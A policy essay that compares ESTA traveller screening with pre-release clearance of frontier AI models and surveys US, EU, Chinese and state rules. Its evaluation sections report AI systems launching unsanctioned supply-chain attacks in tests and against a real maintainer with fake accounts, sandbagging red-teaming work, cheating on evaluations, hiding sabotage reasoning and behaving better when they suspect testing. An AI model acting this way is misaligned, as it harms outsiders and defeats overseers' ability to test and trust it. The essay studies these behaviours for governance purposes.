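Supporters of the VWP argue that countries improve their security in order to join. According to the Congressional Research Service, DHS has told Congress that many non-members complete programme requirements in the hope of admission. DHS runs the programme and has an interest in making this claim, but Israel is a specific example. Israel had required Americans on the Palestinian population register to get permission before entering. To qualify for the VWP, it began allowing Palestinian Americans, including those living in the West Bank, to enter without a visa.

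In 2022 the United States told all members of the Visa Waiver Program that, to stay in it, they must agree to let DHS check travellers against their national databases, including fingerprints and other biometric data. The European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2025) gives 31 December 2026 as the expected date for concluding these agreements. After that, DHS will consider compliance when it reviews each country. Propp (2026), in *Negotiating an EU-US biometric information-sharing agreement*, writes that the EU has never before given a foreign country access to Europeans' data on this scale for border security. He expects EU states to do what is necessary to keep visa-free travel, within the limits of fundamental rights.

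*The EU is about to sell our most sensitive data*, by the digital-rights group EDRi, accuses the Commission of giving in to excessive American demands. EDRi and Propp disagree about whether a deal is desirable, but both accounts imply that visa-free travel gives the United States considerable leverage.

That leverage has not produced quick results. The Council of the European Union authorised negotiations only in December 2025, in *Council Decision (EU) 2025/2640* (2025), and asked the United States to allow an appropriate period before judging whether member states had complied. On 10 September 2026, the Commission proposed signing a framework agreement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposes border security deal with US as visa waiver conditions loom* (2026). The European Parliament must still consent before the Council can conclude it, and the 24 EU states in the VWP then need their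 own agreements with DHS. This fits GAO's 2011 finding that members were slow to sign the earlier agreements when removal was unlikely. All the European members did eventually sign them.

A similar offer for AI would work only if countries outside the scheme had worse access than those inside it. Germans value the VWP because the alternative is a visa application. If an American company already offers its model online in a country, approving that country would add nothing unless the United States first restricted that access, as it did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. Chips are a more promising reward because they are scarce and the United States already requires licences to send them to many countries.

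Governments would also have to believe that the reward would last. Israel spent years trying to join the VWP, whereas Romania lost its place within four months, and the Diffusion Rule lasted about as long. The VWP's own future is also uncertain. In August, Ανδρέου (2026) reported in *Επαναξιολογούν οι ΗΠΑ το πρόγραμμα Visa Waiver, δεν έχουν ενταχθεί νέες χώρες* that unnamed sources had told the Cyprus News Agency that the United States was re-evaluating the whole programme and had admitted no new countries. A government might install better locks in a data centre for a benefit that the next US administration could cancel, but it would be less likely to rewrite its privacy law or admit foreign inspectors, especially if it could use a Chinese model instead.

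## What an advance check can find out about a traveller and about a model

The check on a traveller from a VWP country is quick because it consists mostly of searching records. It can find people on whom some government already has a record. A new AI model has no such record. Learning much about it requires testing, which can take weeks, and the results are harder to interpret than a watchlist match.

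### From the ESTA form to a decision

An ESTA applicant gives personal and passport details, then answers eligibility questions. The version that GAO reproduced in 2011 asked about communicable diseases, drug addiction, arrests, terrorism, plans to work in the United States, child custody disputes and earlier visa refusals. It also asked whether the applicant had taken part in persecution by Nazi Germany or its allies. Hardly anyone who had done so would admit it, but people do disclose old arrests and refused visas, which officials can look into.

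CBP's system then searches its databases. Besides the terrorist watchlist and Interpol's list of missing passports, the Congressional Research Service names the Automated Targeting System and TECS, which border officers use to screen arriving travellers. ESTA searches by name and other biographical details and cannot search fingerprint databases.

If the search confirms something disqualifying, CBP refuses the application. If nothing needs a closer look, CBP approves it, usually within seconds. Otherwise, the application stays pending while staff review it by hand, which can take up to 72 hours. An applicant who reports an earlier visa refusal, for example, goes to manual review.

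Between August 2008 and December 2010, the government received almost 28.6 million ESTA applications and refused 77,132 of them, or about one in 370. Applicants' own answers led to 19,871 of the refusals. Unresolved cases of lost or stolen passports led to another 15,078, because DHS wanted a consular officer to resolve them in person. The largest group, 36,744 or nearly half of the refusals, followed manual reviews by staff, although the system handles most applications automatically.

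These figures do not show how accurate the check was. Many applicants did not know what a crime of "moral turpitude" was, so DHS added a definition to the form in September 2010. DHS also let people reapply if they had answered yes to some questions by mistake. Consular officers at five of the six embassies GAO visited said people refused by ESTA frequently got a visa after an interview, but the State Department did not count them.

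A traveller who is refused by mistake therefore loses some time and has to pay a visa fee. An AI scheme with a quick check would need a similar second stage for doubtful models.

### The Texas attacker

ESTA could not use Malik Faisal Akram's history to flag him before he attacked a Texas synagogue in 2022, because the British authorities had not shared that history with the United States. A better computer would not have helped, nor would fingerprints, unless a database had linked them to something worrying. The officer who inspected Akram at the border also admitted him.

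Critics also object that ESTA relies on what applicants choose to report, according to Biometric Update's *Congressional briefing renews concerns over security holes in Visa Waiver Program*. An applicant can lie on the form, and CBP will notice only if another record contradicts the answer.

A clean ESTA result means the applicant disclosed nothing disqualifying and the databases held nothing serious under that name. This is good enough for most tourists, because very few are dangerous and CBP re-checks approved travellers as new information arrives. Nobody knows what share of new frontier models is dangerous, because there have been few of them and each new one may be able to do things no earlier model could.

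### What testers measure before a release

A current review of a frontier model covers many kinds of behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) includes tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests and whether users can trick it into answering them. Other tests look at its health advice, its false statements, whether it obeys restrictions, whether it deceives users, and how easily people can monitor its reasoning. The card also includes results from two outside testers, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation.

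Some of these tests measure capability, such as how well the model can break into a computer network. Others measure conduct, or what the model does when nobody has told it to misbehave. Testers also examine the safeguards around a model, such as filters that block requests for help with an attack. They often switch those filters off to see what the model itself can do, so it may look more dangerous in the test than the version the public gets through a hosted service. Results without the filters are more relevant for an open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards.

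AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a good example of a conduct test. Before the model's public release, AISI tested it with Petri, a tool in which another AI model simulates the surroundings. GPT-6 Astra could type commands and get plausible replies, but nothing it did reached the real internet.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) later reported results for eight models on 100 scenarios of this kind. Each scenario gave the model a hacking exercise, a target it was allowed to attack, and notes on earlier attempts that had failed. The model might then go after an outsider, such as the volunteer who maintains software the target uses, and slip malicious code into that software. This is called a supply-chain attack, and it was plainly outside the exercise. The researchers counted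 how often each model tried to deliver the malicious code, and read its written reasoning to see why it didn't in the other runs.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so in other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
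| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A test like this produces a percentage, and an authority would have to decide at what percentage to refuse a model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which attacked outsiders in AISI's simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. Releasing it may have been reasonable, since AISI had turned off safeguards designed to block such activity. But to treat developers equally, an authority would need to set its pass mark in advance and say whether it applied with the safeguards on or off.

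### How long a test takes

A model test has no natural end, because more runs, longer runs or a harder task might always turn up something new. In AISI's first report on GPT-6 Astra, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), some runs ran out of budget while the model was still at an early stage, such as creating a fake identity. The true rates for later stages may therefore be higher than those measured. Staff also sorted the results into stages by hand, which faster computers would not speed up. In separate work, AISI found that raising an AI agent's computing limit changes its measured capability.

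The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the US currently asks developers to provide certain models for up to 30 days before their first release to selected partners. A month is enough time to run many existing tests, but it may be too short to invent a new test for an ability that nobody expected.

New tests keep arriving after a model's release. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported results on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately built way in. Both models broke in with their safeguards off, and both were already on the market when AISI published the result. A reviewer in August could have tested GPT-6 Astra thoroughly with the older exercises and not known it could do this.

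### What the tests miss

Some misconduct is too rare to show up in a few runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a single hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with several models in July 2026. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

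At a rate of nine in 43, a tester who ran the exercise only five times would have had about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If a model misbehaves in 0.3% of runs, as Mythos 5.1 did in the simulated scenarios, even a tester who did 100 runs would have about a 74% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. That rate could still produce many incidents among millions of users, although ordinary users seldom put a model in situations like those in AISI's tests.

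The July exercise also shows that testing a model can endanger people, unlike searching a database for a traveller's name. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted, and it has since tightened the security of its tests. Fully simulating the test environment is safer still, but a model can then more easily work out that its surroundings are fake.

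In 89% of its runs on the 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in its reasoning that the replies to its commands were fabricated. This makes its 32% attack rate hard to interpret, because a model might do things in an obvious game that it would not do on the real internet. When the institute replayed the July incident in simulation with several models, it left GPT-6 Astra out of the results for this reason.

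A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave better than it otherwise would. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models, which attacked far less, raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better conduct, since greater awareness of the test might explain it. The fall from 60% to 0.3% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 could mean that Anthropic fixed the problem, that the newer model recognises the test, or some of each.

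An agent can learn a lot about its surroundings. In April 2026 AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a closed test environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Better test design can make it harder for models to tell a test from real use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built tests that models could not reliably distinguish from records of real use. But that work appeared in April, before GPT-6 Astra, and testers may have to keep improving their simulations with each new generation of models.

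The nearest equivalent to the ESTA questionnaire is asking a model about its own conduct, which works badly. Järviniemi and colleagues took the notes that Mythos 5 had been working from just before its real attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, the model, when asked, answered more often than not that the attack would do harm and was out of bounds. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it carried on with the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three runs out of 25. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they answered, if asked, that attacking would hurt real people.

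A model may also hold back. In *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, Kovacs (2026) reported in November that GPT-6 Astra had quietly underperformed on safety research, including red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and that OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed it. If a model did the same in a hacking test, the testers would underestimate its ability. Cheating can instead raise a score, and AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

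Testers are more likely to notice such things if they can read a model's reasoning. AISI tested whether models would sabotage safety research. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, continued sabotage it had already reasoned about, its visible work hid what its reasoning revealed. The figure for two older models was 5–8%. A law on advance clearance would therefore need to give examiners access to the model's full reasoning, which developers do not generally show to customers.

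With both travellers and models, a bad result is stronger evidence than a clean one. A terrorist watchlist match is a good reason to stop somebody, but Akram had no match and was free to travel. A model that breaks into a well-defended network has shown that it can, while one that fails may have lacked time, tools or willingness.

### An invented example with two lanes

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an authority receives 40 releases a year and each needs 30 days of review by one team. The authority would need 40 × 30 = 1,200 review days a year. If each team works 230 days a year, that would take more than five teams.

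Suppose that 30 of the 40 releases are minor updates, which a computer clears. The other ten need 10 × 30 = 300 review days, which one team could manage if it worked almost continuously. CBP handles millions of applications in the same way, by reserving its staff for the few that need them.

Developers would still have to queue at busy times. If three applied in the same week, a single team reviewing one model at a time would finish the third review about 90 days later. An authority that wanted to answer everyone within a month would need spare teams, which would have little to do in quieter months.

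The saving also depends on how many updates qualify as minor. If only 15 did, the other 25 would need 750 review days, more than two teams could complete in a year working every day. If 30 did, a two-day test of each would add 60 days, bringing the total to 360, nearly a full year for one team.

### What could safely use the quick lane

Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. The attack rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, an improvement at least on paper. But it rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and an automated check that approved small version changes would have cleared the newer model. Developers also choose version numbers themselves, so they could give a major new model only a small increase.

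The safest candidate is a model whose weights have not changed. A hash is a short code calculated from the file of weights, and changing even one number in the file will almost certainly produce a different hash. If the hash matches that of a model the authority has already reviewed, the model is the same, even if its name or price has changed. Comparing hashes is the closest AI equivalent of ESTA's database search, and it would take very little time.

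The authority would also need to know what the developer has connected to the model. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code in AISI's scenarios, but it mainly cited practical obstacles as its reason for stopping. An update that gave such a model a working email account or more time for each task could remove an obstacle without changing the weights. The authority might therefore allow a model with unchanged weights into the quick lane only if it had the same tools as before, or fewer, and safeguards at least as strong.

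Changes that only restrict a model could usually qualify as well. A developer that blocks a new category of dangerous request, or disconnects a tool after an incident, should not have to wait a month for permission. The authority could ask to be notified and check afterwards that the change did what the developer said it would.

Retraining is harder to deal with, because it changes the weights and can change behaviour well beyond what the developer intended. An authority could give retrained models a middle stage like ESTA's "pending" status. A computer would repeat the tests from the previous review and refer the model to human examiners if any result differed by more than a set margin.

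The margin would have to apply to improvements as well as declines. Mythos 5.1 would easily have passed a computer check for worse results alone, but AISI finds its sudden improvement hard to explain. A large fall in misconduct, together with more frequent remarks about being tested, should therefore lead to a manual review. The examiners could then try the model in situations it had less reason to recognise as tests.

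Developers might also split one large change into a dozen small ones, each within the margin. To prevent this, the authority could compare every update with the last version its staff fully reviewed, not with the previous month's release. A retrained open-weight model should probably always get a full review, because the developer could not recall the copies if the model were wrongly approved through the quick lane.

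Under these rules, most of the 30 "minor" updates in the invented example would need some testing if the developers had retrained the models. Some would then need a full review, so the authority would be wise to budget for at least two teams.

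## Existing rules on reporting or clearing a model before release

No rule in force in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model. Developers there must publish or file reports, and US officials test some models before release by agreement with the developers. China goes further, because its regulator can keep a service from the public by declining to accept the developer's filing.

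The table compares these schemes with a bill in Congress and a proposal from OpenAI. It separates whether an authority can refuse a release from what happens if it doesn't answer, because an authority that can never refuse may still delay a release if developers have to wait for its answer.

| Scheme | Trigger | What the developer provides | Time the state has | If the state does not answer | Can the state refuse? |
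|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | A classified threshold for hacking ability | Access to the model before other trusted partners get it | Up to 30 days | The developer may go ahead | The order gives no such power |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | More than 10²⁵ training operations | Early notice, then a risk report by the time of release | No set time | The developer may go ahead | Not in advance, but it can order a withdrawal later |
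| China's generative AI rules | A public service able to influence opinion | A security assessment and a filing | 30 working days on paper | In practice the developer waits | Yes, by not accepting the filing |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations | A public report by the time of release | None | The developer may go ahead | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ training operations | A public report by the time of release | None | The developer may go ahead | No |
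| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 10²⁶ training operations | A public report by the time of release; larger developers also register | None | The developer may go ahead | Only by emergency order |
| OpenAI's proposal | The "most capable" models | The model, for a government evaluation | A deadline set by law | The developer may go ahead without penalty | No |

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. An earlier draft of the order, which the White House scrapped in May, would have required 90 days of testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*.

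The signed version, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is less demanding. It gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, helps to develop classified tests of hacking ability, and its director decides which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days and help them choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, so that organisations such as hospitals, banks and utilities can repair their systems first.

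The order counts the 30 days back from release to the other trusted partners, not from public release as news reports often say. If a developer planned to give a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, officials could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. The order doesn't specify how to count if the developer plans no partner stage. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the order's terms.

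A traveller can easily find out whether she needs an ESTA, though she can't see the watchlists. Under the order, the threshold itself may be secret, so a developer may have to ask the government whether its model is covered.

Under the order, nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause prevents officials from using the section as the legal basis for a licence, but it does not promise that the government will never block a release. Another part of the order preserves any powers agencies have under other laws. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models.

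### The framework that companies could not copy

Officials showed the finished framework to a group of companies on 4 August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported its main terms from people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer limits its own employees' access, keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part and encouraged companies to submit versions close to the planned release. Reviewing a near-final version makes the results more relevant but leaves less time to fix serious problems.

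The framework excludes open-weight models and states that it does not restrict them once they have been released. The government has exempted the releases for which an advance check would matter most, because developers can't recall open weights. One possible reason is that the best open-weight models are Chinese and their developers would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA, but the exemption also covers American companies.

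The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The next day, Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported a worry that other companies may not join because they know too little about it. A second Axios article, *Scoop* (2026), reported on 9 September that even companies at the meeting were largely working from memory, because officials had not let them scan or photograph the document. One source summarised the document's definition of a covered model as the government telling the industry "you know what I mean". The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked among other things whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

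A company that talks to officials regularly can manage with a vague definition while the scheme is voluntary. A mandatory rule would need a clearer definition, because a developer could not otherwise tell whether it was breaking the law.

### CAISI's agreements and the release of GPT-5.6

Before the order, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, was already testing models under agreements with developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first two agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, which gave it access to major new models before and after release. By May 2026 CAISI also had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Settra (2026) in *The Framework Newsletter*. These agreements let CAISI test a model and tell the developer what it found, but they don't let it block a model's release.

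A government request changed who could use GPT-5.6 when it was released in the summer of 2026. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone, but on 26 June it released it only to a small group of partners, and said it did so at the government's request. It had told the government which partners were taking part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to reach general availability as fast as it could. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, collects these statements.

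The preview came more than a month before the framework was finished, so it shows what the government could obtain by asking. The request and the green light 12 days later resemble an authorisation, but officials published no findings about the model, and it is not publicly known what they would have done if OpenAI had refused.

### Reports due by the day of release

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the Commission may hear of a model while it is still in training. The developer can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission's decision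 affects which duties apply but does not delay the release.

Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. A code of practice completed in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it write a report on each model's risks and safeguards and give the Commission's AI Office access to it by the time they put the model on the EU market. A company acting in good faith can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

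The AI Office may therefore receive a long technical report on launch day and need weeks to assess it. The main enforcement powers apply after release. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Unlike the American framework, the Act covers open-weight models that pose systemic risk, although a recall cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded.

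The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, has applied since January 2026. A developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a report on it by the time of release. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the report must include the model's intended uses, the languages it supports and a way to contact the company. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The Carnegie Endowment explains that catastrophic risk means the risk of a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in certain ways such as helping to create a biological weapon.

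A developer in California can therefore publish its report and release the model at the same time. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, such as a false or missing report, but it doesn't decide whether the risks are acceptable. This is notification in the sense used earlier, except that the developer notifies the public as well as the state.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is now very similar to California's law. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, and the state could have taken them to court. The governor and legislature dropped the ban in later amendments that brought the act closer to California's law. The act also requires large developers to file a statement of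 who owns them.

Both states have kept their laws despite federal pressure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Trump administration's attempts to remove regulation it considers burdensome, including a December 2025 order on a national AI policy, while states have continued to pass laws.

The rules also set different deadlines for developers to report incidents. California allows 15 days for a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours. The EU code allows two to 15 days depending on the harm, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights. The unpublished US framework has no process for companies to report incidents publicly, according to Axios, although OpenAI's agents had recently broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

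California counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, and bill text published by the New York State Senate has the same condition. If a thief copied a frontier model and used it quietly for months without injuring or killing anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft under that heading.

### China's filing system

China's measures, in force since August 2023, require a company offering a generative AI service to the public to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the system through its national and provincial offices. A company may use an unfiled model internally or offer it only abroad, so the requirement is an entry control, like the hypothetical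 Japanese rule discussed earlier.

Companies wait for a filing number before launching a generative AI service to the public, and provincial officials examine and test the service before passing the application to the national office. The written rules more closely resemble registration. The 2022 algorithm rules, on which the system is built, let a company file within ten working days after its service starts. The regulator then has 30 working days to issue a filing number if the papers are complete, or to explain why it will not.

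A Chinese national standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The second limit stops a developer from passing by making its model refuse almost everything. China's procedure is the closest to ESTA, but China uses it largely to control what people read. The standard's first category of risk is content that violates "core socialist values", and a model could meet both limits while being very good at breaking into computer networks.

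The regulator had listed 302 generative services by the end of 2024. An app that only connects to a model already filed has a quicker route, in which the developer registers the app with the local office and displays the model's name and filing number. This resembles the quick lane for unchanged weights and shows that an authority can run two lanes at a fairly large scale. The system would be harder to copy in a country where developers could challenge the regulator's political judgements in court.

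### Bills in Congress

According to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026), members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026. Bills that do not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which six members from both parties introduced in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, to which it was referred on 23 July. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report on the model before or at release. For a confidential release, the developer could delay publishing the report if it gives the report to the Commerce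 Department by the time of release.

The duties increase with the size of the company:

- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and register with the Commerce Department. It may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current registration, which it renews each year.
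- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending must also retain a licensed outside organisation, which assesses its safety practices at least every six months.

The registration requirement is more like a passport requirement than an ESTA requirement. The developer pays a fee and states who owns it and whom to contact, and the bill gives officials no discretion to reject a complete statement because they dislike the developer's next model. The outside assessment examines how well the company controls catastrophic risk, but it follows the assessor's schedule rather than taking place before each release.

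The bill treats publishing a hosted model's weights as a substantial modification, so the developer would need to publish a new report beforehand or at the same time. It also counts unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident whether or not anyone is hurt, which closes the gap in the state definitions. Developers would have 72 hours to report such access.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model, including its use inside the company, after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, and renewals would require a new finding. The power is for stopping a particular danger, and developers would not ordinarily have to wait for a decision. Officials could still use it before a release if they learned of the danger in time.

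*Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, welcomes the emergency power but notes that the bill provides no money to run the scheme. It estimates that the top tier contains about five companies. Only the outside organisations assessing those companies would have to refer an imminent danger to the Secretary, so the warning system would be weakest for smaller developers. The bill would also displace the reporting rules in SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. The commentary objects that officials could raise the computing threshold but never lower it, so dangerous models could fall below it if developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing.

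An older Senate bill comes closer to requiring clearance. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models above 10²⁶ operations. Nobody could deploy such a model without complying with the programme. To comply, a developer would have to take part and provide the information the department requests, but would not need a favourable result. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

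A narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, has moved further. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 in June. It would give CAISI a basis in statute, making it harder for a future administration to abolish. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, the committee's chairman supported more money for CAISI than the bill then offered but did not specify an amount.

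### If the examiner misses the deadline

OpenAI published a proposal for compulsory testing on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed the order. It wants Congress to require a CAISI evaluation before the public release of the most capable models, once CAISI has the staff and expertise to do this. CAISI would recommend safeguards. The developer would decide whether to release the model, but would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, for example because it was short of staff, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

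Under ESTA, by contrast, a traveller cannot board while CBP's decision is pending. A slow review therefore burdens the applicant, whereas under OpenAI's rule the public would get a model that nobody in government had finished testing.

The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. In the invented example above, three models arrived in the same week and one team needed 30 days to evaluate each. Under a 30-day deadline, the team would finish only the first, and developers could release the other two without a completed evaluation. Developers might learn to submit at busy times. The Institute suggests a time-limited extension instead, or enough funding for CAISI to keep up. It estimates that an earlier draft bill implied about $100 million a year, and expects a shortage of experts to be a greater constraint than computing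 power.

Governments sometimes let an applicant proceed if they don't respond by a deadline. Under US drug law, a company that applies to test a new medicine on people may start after 30 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) orders it to hold. The company needs explicit approval to sell the medicine. The 30-day rule works because the FDA can stop a trial during that period or later. OpenAI's evaluator could not stop anything, so the deadline would only end the duty to wait.

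OpenAI's proposal would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems without a recognised safety evaluation. This might keep developers co-operating after a missed deadline, because a developer that released an untested model could lose government customers until a recognised evaluator had tested it. This loss would matter less to a company that sold mostly to consumers.

A better rule might combine a deadline with one extension. CAISI would have 30 days to examine a model and could take another 30 if it published a reason, such as an unexplained result. After that, the developer could release the model unless an official with legal power to block it issued a written order. An understaffed examiner could then delay a product for a month but not indefinitely, though the extra month would be useful only if Congress had funded the staff to use it.

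In September, OpenAI again asked Congress to pass mandatory AI safety rules before it adjourned. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* observes that the rules OpenAI listed, which include evaluation before release, resemble the system the EU had just agreed to scale back.

### The case for licensing in 2023

The best-known early argument for licensing is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues. Its co-authors included staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The paper gives three reasons why ordinary regulation after release might fail: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and a model's abilities can spread quickly once others copy or reproduce it. It recommends safety standards and reports to regulators, followed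 by some way to enforce the standards, with options including a licence to deploy or even develop a frontier model.

They warned that licensing could slow innovation and help established companies, and wanted it limited to the most capable models.

Much of the feared harm was speculative in 2023. AISI's hacking tests have since supported the first reason, but they give less support to the case for a single check before release, because the examiners did not have some of those tests until after release.

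### Who has the legal power

Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argued a month before the order that the president probably could not force companies to submit models for vetting. They considered the laws most likely to be used:

- The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct industry to make what national defence needs. President Biden relied on it in 2023 to require AI test results, under an order that Trump later rescinded. Ball and Frazier argue that its information-gathering powers are meant for things like finding weak points in supply chains, and do not clearly extend to compelling a company to hand over a model.
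- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act would need what they call stretched interpretations, which courts would probably reject.

They recommended a voluntary test by CAISI lasting two or three weeks. If CAISI found that a model threatened critical systems, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. If CISA's director then found that a significant incident was likely to occur imminently, the agency could draw on an existing fund to help hospitals, local governments and others prepare. Companies would have good reason to agree to the test, because no developer wants to have skipped it before a wave of cyberattacks.

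The June order largely followed this voluntary route but gave the NSA a larger role. Ball and Frazier's list left out export-control law, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic within six weeks of their article. That law concerns foreign access, so it is an awkward basis for vetting a release to Americans, though in practice it was enough to take two models away from the public. So the government had more power to stop a release than Ball and Frazier implied, but still no clear power to require an examination first.

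### Delay, cost and foreign competition

The Center for Data Innovation objects to mandatory approval even if Congress authorises it. It considers AI models closer to speech or publishing than to medicines, and notes that the US has long rejected government approval before publication. Its main practical objection is delay. Developing a model often takes months, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft.

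That comparison probably overstates the delay. The current American review lasts up to 30 days, and the government held back GPT-5.6's broad launch for about 12 days. But the uncertainty may harm a company more than the delay itself. In June, OpenAI could tell its customers that it was working towards general availability, but not when the government would agree to it. A published deadline would remove much of that uncertainty, which is presumably one reason OpenAI asks for one.

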